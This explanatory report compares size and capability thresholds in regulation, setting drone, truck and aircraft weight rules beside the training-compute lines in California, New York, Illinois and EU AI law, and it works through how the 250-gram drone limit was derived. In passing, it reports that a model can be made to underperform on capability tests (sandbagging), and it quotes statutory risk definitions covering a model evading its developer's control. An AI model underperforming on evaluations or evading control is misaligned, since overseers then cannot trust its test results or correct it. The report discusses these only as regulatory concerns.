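# Size Thresholds and Capability Thresholds in Regulating Autonomous Systems

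## What a scoping threshold does and which rules are compared

A scoping threshold is a measurable line that decides whether a rule applies to a product, a model or a firm. Regulators set these thresholds by the weight of drones and trucks, the stall speed of light aircraft and, since 2023, the amount of arithmetic used to make an AI model. In the United States, a hobbyist need not register a 249-gram drone. If a heavier battery brings the drone to 252 grams, the owner must register with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the drone must ordinarily broadcast its identity and position in flight. California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, covers a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 arithmetic operations but not a nearly identical one trained with 9.9 × 10^25. The developer of the covered model must publish a report about it no later than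 the day of release.

European rules cover both of the smaller products. The operator of a 249-gram drone must register if the drone carries a camera and is not a toy, and the EU's threshold for AI models is one-tenth of California's.

The drone rules exist because drones can hit people and aircraft. California's statute is aimed at catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's reproduction of the text, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. No one can measure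 that risk before training starts, but a company can estimate how many operations it is about to run. Weight and operation counts are proxies, meaning quantities that regulators use because they are easier to measure than the harm they stand for.

A proxy for risk can fail in two ways. It can be over-inclusive, covering things that pose little risk, such as a 300-gram foam glider that never leaves an empty field, or under-inclusive, missing things that pose a lot, such as a 240-gram drone over a packed stadium. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, calls over-inclusion in AI law "a compliance tax" on developers whose models come nowhere near catastrophic risk, and under-inclusion a gap in the regime where it was supposed to apply. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other,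 while a better proxy can reduce both.

A notch is a point where a tiny change in the measured quantity causes a jump in legal duties. The drone rule has one at about 250 grams, where the full registration requirement takes effect. A fee charged by the gram would have no notch, because each extra gram would raise the fee by the same small amount. The larger the jump in duties, the more a manufacturer gains by staying just below the threshold.

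### Training compute, and what 10^26 operations cost

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A model of the kind these laws cover is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. A computer feeds the model a piece of text or other data, compares the model's prediction with what came next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Each pass comes down to multiplications and additions. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation.

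FLOP is a count of computing operations, while FLOPS, whose last letter stands for "per second", is a speed. People often confuse the two. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines the unit as operations per second. The statutes count total operations, and the three American state laws include the computing that the developer later uses to fine-tune the model or otherwise materially modify it.

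How much is 10^26? A laptop that managed a trillion operations per second would need about three million years. Companies do it with specialized chips. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip from 2023 on, peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. Suppose a training run gets 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Then:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.

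A cluster of 25,000 such chips would finish in a little under four months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs around $140 million, before salaries, failed experiments and data. Newer chips do several times more work per second, so the same number of operations costs less over time. A run at 10^25, the European figure, needs a tenth as much, or 7 million chip-hours and about $14 million. Legislators have used similar prices. CSIS notes that an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, paired 10^26 operations with a compute cost of at least $100 million.

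The exponents make the two AI lines look like neighbors. They are as far apart as a 250-gram drone and a 2.5-kilogram one.

### Light duties and heavy duties

The duty a threshold triggers matters as much as where the threshold lies. Some thresholds trigger a light duty, such as registering, notifying an authority or publishing a document, and the product goes ahead unchanged. For example, registering recreational drones with the FAA costs $5 for three years. Other thresholds trigger a heavy duty, such as certification, an outside audit or a ban, which can delay a product, force a redesign or keep it off the market.

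Scoping errors do much more harm in a certification rule than in a registration rule. A registration rule that covers too much makes some people fill in an unnecessary form, while a certification rule that covers too much keeps harmless products from being built. If the rule misses a dangerous product, the authority lacks some information under registration, but the public goes without the safeguard under certification. A crude number may therefore be good enough for a registry but a poor basis for a ban, so anyone judging a threshold should ask early which kind of duty it triggers.

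The American state laws on frontier AI use two thresholds to determine a company's duties. Crossing 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, which alone brings only light duties. The company must publish a short report with each new model, giving its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California, and within 72 hours under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law.

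A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, counts as a large frontier developer and has more duties. It must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. In New York, the attorney general's civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that crosses 10^26 operations has duties but doesn't face those fines.

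A duty that requires little can still carry a heavy sanction. New York bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the oversight office's costs. The statement contains little more than names, addresses, owners and contact people. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, failing to file can cost a developer $1,000 a day.

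The European Union's AI Act relies more on a single threshold. Article 51, reprinted in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, applies the extra duties to models with "high impact capabilities" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. A developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A covered developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers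 up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

None of the compute thresholds in these four laws requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. Aviation rules have required this kind of approval for decades, and it is the heaviest duty in the comparison.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The US physical thresholds come from the FAA's rules on drone registration, small drones (Part 107), ultralights (Part 103) and light-sport aircraft, and from the federal motor carrier regulations. The European drone thresholds come from Regulations 2019/945 and 2019/947. Several thresholds are based on maximum take-off mass, the greatest mass at which an aircraft or drone may take off, including fuel or battery and load. The truck thresholds are based on gross vehicle weight rating (GVWR), the maximum loaded weight a manufacturer declares for a road vehicle.

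| Rule | Quantity | Line | Duty it triggers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drones, recreational | Take-off weight | More than 0.55 lb (about 250 g) | Owner registers; drone broadcasts its identity | Light |
| US drones, other uses (Part 107) | Take-off weight | Under 55 lb (25 kg) | Registration at any weight and a remote pilot certificate; from 55 lb, an individual exemption or certification | Light below, heavy above |
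| EU drone registration | Take-off mass, impact energy, camera | 250 g, or more than 80 joules on impact, or any non-toy drone with a camera | Operator registers | Light |
| EU open category | Maximum take-off mass, by class | C0 under 250 g; C1 under 900 g or 80 joules; C2 under 4 kg; C3 and C4 under 25 kg | Rising limits on flight near people; pilot training | Light |
| EU specific category | Mass and type of operation | 25 kg or more, above 120 m, or out of the pilot's sight | Authorization after a risk assessment, or a declaration for standard cases | Heavy |
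| EU certified category | Function and size | Carries people or high-risk dangerous goods, or is 3 m or larger and built to fly over crowds | Certification of drone and operator | Heavy |
| US ultralights, powered | Empty weight, fuel, speed, seats | Under 254 lb, at most 5 gallons, 55 knots and one seat | None below; above, aircraft certification and a pilot certificate | Heavy |
| US light-sport airplanes | Stall speed, seats | At most 61 knots in landing configuration and four seats | Maker declares compliance with industry standards; above, type certification | Heavy above |
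| US trucks, automated ones included | GVWR | 10,001 lb (4,536 kg) in interstate commerce | Federal carrier safety rules | Moderate |
| US truck drivers | GVWR | 26,001 lb (11,794 kg) | Commercial driver's license | Heavy |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training compute | 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation, copyright policy | Light |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training compute, as a presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Heavy |
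| California, New York, Illinois: frontier developers | Training compute | More than 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report, incident reports | Light |
| California, New York, Illinois: large frontier developers | Training compute and revenue | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million | Published risk framework; in Illinois, a yearly audit | Moderate; heavy in Illinois |
| AI developers' own policies | Tested capability | A described ability, with no common number | Safeguards that the company sets for itself | Heavy, self-imposed |

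Some of the AI thresholds are law but do not bind anyone yet. California's act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's amended act and the Illinois act both start on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays its framework and audit duties until 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives older figures for New York, a $100 million floor on compute cost and a catastrophe threshold of 100 people. The amended text has no cost floor and sets the catastrophe threshold at more than 50 people, as California does.

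Many of the thresholds have a second condition. The 250-gram exemption in the United States covers only recreational flying, so a wedding photographer has to register a drone of any weight. The federal 10,001-pound threshold applies to trucks used in interstate commerce, whether a person or software is driving. States can add their own rules for automated trucks. California's motor vehicle department had barred automated vehicles at or above that weight from public roads, and it began rewriting the restriction in 2025.

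The developers' own thresholds are capability thresholds, which depend on what a system can do, judged by tests or by its declared function. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is typical. A model reaches its "High" tier if, for example, it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, and it then needs safeguards before release. The EU's certified drone category also depends on function, since a drone built to carry passengers belongs there at any weight.

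The state laws combine a compute threshold set by the legislature with capability thresholds chosen by each large frontier developer. The developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then follow that framework.

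## Choosing the quantity to regulate by

Before a regulator can choose a number, it has to choose what the number counts. Rules now in force count grams, joules, knots, arithmetic operations and dollars, and some of these separate dangerous products from harmless ones much better than others. A good quantity passes six tests:

1. It predicts harm. Products with more of it do more damage, or do damage more often.
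2. A company can measure it cheaply.
3. A company knows its value before building the product, or at least before selling it.
4. Outsiders can check it.
5. Manipulating it is costly. Ideally, a company can get under the line only by making the product less dangerous.
6. It spares small firms, which can least afford lawyers and auditors.

The tests come from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, but they apply equally well to drones and trucks. No quantity passes all six. Harm would do perfectly on the first test, but nobody can measure it until it has happened. Risk estimates do next best on that test, though for a new technology they rest on little historical data and a lot of expert judgment. Quantities that are easy to measure tend to be less directly tied to harm. Heim and Koessler would therefore use crude proxies only to trigger light requirements.

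### Why physical quantities start ahead

A moving object carries energy E = ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. When it hits a person, some of that energy breaks skin and bone, so the injury depends directly on mass. The EU's 80-joule threshold for drones uses this formula. A 250-gram drone carries 80 joules at about 25 meters per second, and a 900-gram drone at about 13. Ignoring air resistance, the lighter drone would have to fall 33 meters to reach that energy and the heavier one only 9.

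For drones that fall from a height, mass alone does nearly as well, because air resistance limits their speed. An inspector can therefore roughly estimate the impact energy by weighing the drone. The top falling speed depends on weight divided by frontal area. For drones of the same shape and build, frontal area grows with the two-thirds power of mass, so the square of that speed grows with the one-third power and the impact energy with the four-thirds power. A drone twice as heavy lands with about two and a half times the energy.

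When a truck of mass M and a car of mass m collide and lock together, the car's speed changes by M/(M + m) times their closing speed, and that change causes much of the injury to the people inside. For an 1,800-kilogram car, the change is 72 percent of the closing speed if the truck is at the 4,536-kilogram federal threshold, and 95 percent if the truck weighs 36,000 kilograms. Mass therefore matters on the road too, but a truck eight times heavier makes this kind of crash far less than eight times worse.

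Speed alone is of little use as a measure unless the products are similar in size, as light aircraft are. The US light-sport rule uses stall speed, the slowest speed at which the wings still hold the airplane up, which is roughly the slowest at which a pilot can land it in a field. An airplane landing at 61 knots carries 84 percent more kinetic energy per kilogram than one landing at 45. Aircraft category combines several quantities and can also include function, so it can account for things that weight does not reflect, such as whether anyone is on board.

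Training compute is related to injury only indirectly. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more compute lowers a model's loss (the error in its predictions), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect. If, for illustration, each had a correlation of 0.8 in absolute value and compute had no other connection to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

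Even a very capable model does harm only if someone with access misuses it or if it acts badly itself, whereas a 900-gram drone hits just as hard whoever owns it. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives the example of two models trained with the same number of operations, which a compute threshold treats alike even though only one then went through safety training.

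### How the candidates score

Heim and Koessler rated eleven AI metrics in what they call a first-pass ranking. The table below uses their ratings for training compute, number of users and tested capability, except in a few cells. The other rows are judgments based on the physics above and on how companies record each quantity.

| Quantity | Predicts harm | Cheap to measure | Known before building | Outsiders can check | Costly to manipulate | Spares small firms |
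|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Medium to high | High | Yes | High | High if weighed, medium if the maker declares it | Low |
| Impact energy | High | Medium | Estimate | Medium | High | Low |
| Speed | Medium | Medium | Estimate | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Aircraft category | Medium to high | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training compute | Medium, disputed | High, disputed | Yes | High if rented, medium if owned | Medium to high | High now, falling |
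| Training cost | Low to medium | Medium | Estimate | Low to medium | Medium | High |
| Developer revenue | Low | High | Yes | High for listed companies | Medium | High |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | No | Medium | High | Medium |
| Tested capability | Medium to high | Medium | No, only before release | Medium | Low to medium | Low on its own |

Physical quantities do badly on the last test because a three-person workshop can build a heavy drone. Training compute does well because few organizations can pay for 10^26 operations.

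Tested capability is more closely related to harm than compute is, but a developer can choose favorable tests or make a model do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Showing that a model lacks an ability is also harder than showing that it has one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that if finding a dangerous ability brings a model under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

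Heim and Koessler would rate tested capability higher for its effect on small firms, since capable models are expensive to make. But a rule based on test results requires every developer to run the tests to learn whether the rule applies. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that this would be ruinous for startups and would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk. The objection is much weaker if an inexpensive filter first determines which models need testing.

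The number of users is a suitable measure for harms that grow as more people rely on a system, such as the failure of a widely used system. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats having 10,000 registered business users as one sign that a model may pose systemic risk. But a developer learns the number only after release, which is too late if someone steals the model or misuses it in the first week.

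Training cost and training compute look interchangeable, since one buys the other, but over time they drift in opposite directions. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that a dollar buys twice as much computing on machine-learning chips every 2.1 years. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. Take a developer that always trains just under a fixed line:

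- Under a compute line, better algorithms give it the equivalent of 2.5 times more training each year, or 16 times more after three years.
- Under a dollar line, it also gets 1.4 times more operations each year for the same money. The combined gain is 3.5 times a year, or 43 times after three years.

A dollar threshold therefore continues to exempt small firms, but increasingly capable models fall below it. A compute threshold remains a better guide to harm but exempts fewer firms each year. If hardware keeps improving at the pace Heim and Koessler cite, a training run of 10^26 operations will cost a tenth as much after about seven years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25.

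Compute is also easier than cost for outsiders to check. A cloud provider can count a customer's operations without seeing the customer's code or data, whereas training cost depends on private discounts and on how a company accounts for chips it already owns. But when a developer trains in its own data centers, no outside provider can confirm the count, so compute still does not rate highly on this criterion. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that checking a compute figure may require the ability to monitor the developer's machines.

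### The dispute over training compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. In their two-stage scheme, a compute threshold first excludes the great majority of models, which are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Developers of models above the threshold notify the government, test their models and assess the risks. The results then determine which safeguards each model needs, and developers can drop early precautions, such as tighter security around the weights, if the tests show they are unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of carrying out a full ecological risk assessment only after a contaminant passes a set concentration.

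They would leave compute out of most AI law, because discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system and copyright problems arise with models of any size.

The strongest argument for size thresholds is that they are harder to manipulate. If the design and training method stay the same, a developer that cuts compute to get under the threshold also gets a less capable, and so somewhat less dangerous, model. The same is true of a drone maker that reduces a drone's weight. By contrast, a developer can lower a model's benchmark score without making the model less capable. The argument for size thresholds weakens when the developer can change the training method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's outputs, among the ways to reach comparable capability with far less compute.

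In an essay, Hooker calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere, which drew on the essay for *The Limits of Thresholds*, its primer for policymakers. Cohere has a commercial interest in where such thresholds are set, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

Hooker begins with the performance of small models. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (weights) rose from 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent in about two years. Hooker credits cleaner data, training on the outputs of stronger models, access to tools and longer inputs, all of which add few or no operations to the official count. The leaderboard sorts models by parameters, which weakens this evidence, because a small model trained on a great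 deal of data can use as many operations as a larger one trained on little.

To justify a particular size threshold, a regulator would need to know at what scale a dangerous ability appears. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between compute and loss, forecast a model's average error in predicting text. But many specific abilities follow irregular curves, and researchers often fit those curves to fewer than 100 models.

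Hooker's third argument is that a fixed threshold works only for a quantity whose distribution is stable. Doctors can use a fixed birth weight to decide which infants need extra care because birth weights will look much the same in ten years. Speed limits and blood-alcohol limits have lasted for similar reasons. Training compute is heavily skewed, with a few enormous values, and its whole distribution moves every year.

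Hooker's remedy is a relative threshold. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for specific risks. The EU sets its poverty line in a similar way, at 60 percent of median income. Regulators would have a predictable number of models to examine each year, which would help them build expertise. But a developer could not know before training how its model would rank against models that others had yet to finish. A percentile also selects the same share of models whether all of that year's models are harmless or half are dangerous.

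Heim and Koessler answer that the essay lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for. The two papers agree that compute is a crude proxy, but disagree about whether a crude filter is useful and how quickly it will become less so. Heim and Koessler expected this to happen slowly. They estimated that improvements made after the main training run were equivalent to at most a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, and were unlikely to lift a model past others trained with vastly more. For this reason, and because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the compute used, they advised regulators to count only the main run.

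Events have supported Hooker on the speed of decay. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They consider it almost certain that o1-mini used fewer than 10^26 operations, though OpenAI had not published the figure. By mid-2025, industry observers put the share of compute used after the main training run at 10 to 20 percent.

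Such models also do better with more computing time per question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold could become as powerful as those above it if a user uses enough compute on each answer. A threshold that counted this compute would depend on how people run the model as well as on the model itself. The gains have limits, since a model at GPT-4's level might benefit little from 100,000 times more compute per answer.

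Heim and Koessler's idea of a filter has held up better. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that cost and compute may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate the risks of AI systems well themselves. Transformer suggests adjusting the filter by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even for producing answers, or by covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold, and admits that this is "a bit of a fudge."

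Compute alone is therefore enough to trigger a duty as light as California's short transparency report. The EU attaches heavier duties to a lower threshold, which makes the developer's right to rebut the presumption much more important. Heim and Koessler accept the EU design provided that the detailed codes of practice tie safeguards to test results.

### California's four kinds of threshold

Hooker and Heim and Koessler were arguing over one metric. Bommasani and colleagues stepped back and sorted the options into four kinds, with a precedent for each:

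- **Developer-level** thresholds look at the company, for example its headcount. US workplace safety rules excuse businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping certain injury logs.
- **Cost-level** thresholds look at what went into the product, and the group puts training compute here. The Clean Air Act requires permits for certain plants that emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, and for other plants at 250 tons.
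- **Evaluation-based** thresholds, which the group calls model-level, look at how the product performs in tests. For example, a laboratory measures the lead in a children's product against a limit of 100 parts per million.
- **Impact-based** thresholds look at what happens after release. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

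A starting rule is to match the kind of threshold to the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to protect startups can use headcount or revenue. One that fears misuse of a particular ability should look at test results, and one that fears large-scale disruption should look at impact.

The choice also depends on when a company can learn the value, how hard it is to measure, and whether anyone else can verify it. Research on an earlier AI policy in New York illustrates the verification problem. Companies decided for themselves whether the policy covered them, and so few said it did that it may have had little effect.

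All four options have drawbacks. The group advises against generic developer-level thresholds and says that legislators should never use compute alone, though it may work best as an easy first filter. Evaluations and impact match the purpose of safety law better, but regulators don't yet know which evaluations to trust, and a developer that releases its weights openly may not know how many people use the model. The group therefore agrees with Heim and Koessler on the role of compute, while accepting most of Hooker's criticisms of it.

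California has since written some of this into law. Under section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code, the state's Department of Technology must review three definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that: "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It recommends changes to the legislature and cannot make them itself. The department must consider:

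- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and it must align with a federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government;
- whether a company can tell before it starts training or deploying a model that the definition will cover it, the earlier the better;
- how simple it is to determine who is covered;
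- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments through an online form until June 1, 2026.

The last three criteria match tests 2, 3 and 4. The list omits two others: whether a definition predicts harm, and whether it resists manipulation. The section's stated goals are that "frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development and that "large frontier developer" should cover well-resourced companies, so a model can meet the definition by being advanced, whether or not it is dangerous. A department that follows the list closely will tend to keep quantities that a company can estimate in advance, such as compute, and pass over tested capability, which nobody knows until the model exists.

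### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should cover companies, and that it is a mistake to search for a better property of models to regulate by. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as a company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work on general-purpose models meant to match or surpass typical human reasoning.

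They argue in part that many of the risks do not come from any single model. A company may guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or let an insider sabotage its safety systems. It may run dozens of small models together, each below any compute threshold, and get results that none could produce alone. A rule that applies to each model also has to define when a model becomes a new one, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models. A company-wide rule can instead require regular reports on any major new capability, whichever models produce it.

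They compare banks with drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after producing it, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A bank's failings can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. They consider AI developers more like banks. They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the list of leading models, which would make a company-based threshold easier for legislators to maintain.

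The usual objection to regulating by company size is that size has little to do with danger. Bommasani and colleagues point out that measures such as headcount can miss Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which are small by some conventional measures, while catching huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that a small organization can build a very influential model. A revenue threshold can also miss a well-funded laboratory that has nothing on sale yet, because it has almost no revenue.

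These objections apply much more strongly to revenue and headcount than to Ball and Ramakrishnan's own trigger, which counts only spending on advanced AI. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and a chatbot would fall outside it. Their trigger is more precise but does worse on other tests. Outsiders cannot easily see how a company divides its research budget, and the sample definition is open to dispute about which projects aim at human-level reasoning. Companies might also split the spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such tricks would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

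The American state laws mix the two approaches by using both compute and revenue thresholds. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, whose amendments first set the revenue threshold at $100 million, explained it as a way to avoid over-burdening smaller startups. It does that, but it cannot by itself distinguish a frontier laboratory from any other large business. An article in Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen, a Chinese model with public weights. If the law counts the compute used to train Qwen together with the compute Airbnb uses to fine-tune it for customer service, Airbnb might technically be a frontier developer. If the law counts only the fine-tuning compute, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could adapt powerful open models without being covered by the statute. The article suggests counting both but narrowing which companies qualify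 as frontier developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach, a rule aimed at the biggest spenders, would not cover firms whose models are well behind the frontier, even though such models may one day be good enough to help many people make biological weapons. They say they have no very good answer to this. A fixed compute threshold would miss the same models if better algorithms had brought their training compute below it.

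## How 250 grams, 10^25 and 10^26 were chosen

A US task force published three pages of arithmetic deriving the 250-gram threshold for drones, so readers can change an assumption and recalculate the threshold. Legislators published nothing comparable for the AI thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations. They set 10^25 just below the largest AI models of 2023 and 10^26 above them.

### Three days in November 2015

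On October 22, 2015, the FAA announced that the legal duty to register aircraft also applied to hobbyists' drones, and that a task force would work out how registration would work. JD Supra (2015), a site that carries law firms' articles, reported that 500,000 to 1 million drones were expected to be sold in the US that holiday season. The task force met from November 3 to November 5 and finished its report on November 21. The FAA published its registration rule in the Federal Register (2015) on December 16.

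The FAA Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) lists 25 members. They included the drone makers DJI, Parrot and 3D Robotics, the camera company GoPro, and the retailers Amazon, Best Buy and Walmart. Associations of airline pilots, private pilots, airport executives, police chiefs and model aircraft fliers also had seats. Companies whose products would fall above or below the 250-gram threshold therefore helped to choose it.

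The members considered speed, kinetic energy, cameras, satellite navigation and the ability to fly autonomously. They chose mass because owners would understand it and so be more likely to comply. They modeled death or serious injury to a person on the ground, but left out collisions with aircraft because nobody had good data on what a small drone does to an engine, propeller or rotor. That was a large omission for a rule meant to protect the national airspace, and the members from crewed aviation recorded their concern.

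### From 80 joules to 250 grams

The calculation starts from a figure in a 2012 report by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, that an object with 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30 percent chance of killing a person it hits on the head. The task force then looked for the mass at which a falling drone has that much energy.

A falling drone speeds up until air resistance equals its weight. From then on it falls at a constant speed, its terminal velocity V:

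mg = ½ρ·C_d·A·V²

Here m is the drone's mass, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³ at sea level). A is the area the drone presents to the air, and C_d, the drag coefficient, describes how strongly its shape resists the flow. Solving for V² and putting the result into E = ½mV² gives the energy on landing:

E = m²g/(ρ·C_d·A), and so m = √(E·ρ·C_d·A/g)

The task force assumed a drag coefficient of 0.3 and an area of 0.02 square meters, or 10 by 20 centimeters. With E at 80 joules:

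m = √(80 × 1.225 × 0.3 × 0.02 ÷ 9.81) = 0.245 kg

A drone of that mass falls at about 25 meters per second, or 57 miles per hour. The members rounded the mass to 250 grams, including everything the drone carries.

Air resistance is a large part of why the limit is as high as 250 grams. In a vacuum, a drone dropped from 500 feet would land at 54.6 meters per second and would need a mass of only 54 grams to carry 80 joules. The square root in the formula also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. Doubling the drag, the area or the tolerated energy raises the permitted mass by only 41 percent.

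### From an impact to deaths per flight hour

An 80-joule drone is dangerous only if it fails and comes down on someone. To estimate how often that would happen, the task force multiplied the drone's area by the number of people per square meter, the share of them outdoors and exposed, and the chance that a hit kills, and then divided by the average number of hours between failures:

0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 100 = 4.7 × 10^-8 deaths per flight hour

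That is about one death in 21 million hours of flying. The density is 10,000 people per square mile, that of a fairly crowded city. The 100 hours between failures was a guess.

The report compares the result with two benchmarks, an acceptable risk of about 10^-9 per hour for commercial air transport and an actual risk of about 5 × 10^-5 for general aviation, which is mostly private flying. It calls the drone risk "reasonably acceptable," but the benchmarks differ by a factor of 50,000, and the members never said which one a drone had to meet. The 250-gram drone's risk is 47 times the airline benchmark, but it would be well below the general aviation benchmark, at 1.6 × 10^-7, even if the drone killed everyone it hit. Some members asked why drones should have to be safer than private planes.

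The 80-joule rule therefore set the number, and almost any number could have passed the risk estimate used to check it. The estimate also has errors in both directions. It overstates the risk by assuming flight over a dense city, although the rules already barred flights over uninvolved people. But it also understates the risk by treating each person as a point, so that a drone hits someone only if the exact center of the head is beneath it. A 10-by-20-centimeter drone can strike a 15-by-20-centimeter head from anywhere within about 0.1 square meters, which makes a hit five times as likely as the formula implies.

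### DJI's answer: 2.2 kilograms

DJI, the world's largest drone maker, had sat on the task force. In December 2016 two of its employees, Stockwell and Schulman, argued in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* (UAS means unmanned aircraft system) that the line should be about 2.2 kilograms. The company had an obvious stake. According to the paper, most civil drones weighed 2.5 kilograms or less, so a 2.2-kilogram line could have put much of the market in the most lightly regulated class. DSIAC's *How 1960s Nuclear-Fallout Math Influences Today's Drone Regulations* (2017), a notice on a US defense information site, fairly calls the paper thorough and "self-serving."

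Stockwell and Schulman began with the drone's drag coefficient. A value of 0.3 is about right for a sports car, while a sphere has 0.5 and a cube about 1. A quadcopter, with its arms and propellers sticking out, is closer to a cube. Changing the coefficient alone raises the result to about 450 grams, and assuming a slightly larger body raises it to 550. They then argued, based on preliminary research, that a drone tends to rotate as it strikes, so perhaps only a third of its energy reaches the victim. This raised the result to 1.1 kilograms. Finally, they replaced 80 joules with 200.

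The formula reproduces these results:

| Assumptions | Drag coefficient | Area (m²) | Energy on landing (J) | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force | 0.3 | 0.02 | 80 | 245 g |
| Same drone, falling narrow side down | 0.3 | 0.01 | 80 | 173 g |
| Blunter shape | 1 | 0.02 | 80 | 447 g |
| Blunter and larger | 1 | 0.03 | 80 | 547 g |
| Also, one-third of the energy reaches the victim | 1 | 0.03 | 240 | 948 g |
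| Same, larger again | 1 | 0.04 | 240 | 1.1 kg |
| One-third of the energy, 200 J tolerated | 1 | 0.065 | 600 | 2.2 kg |

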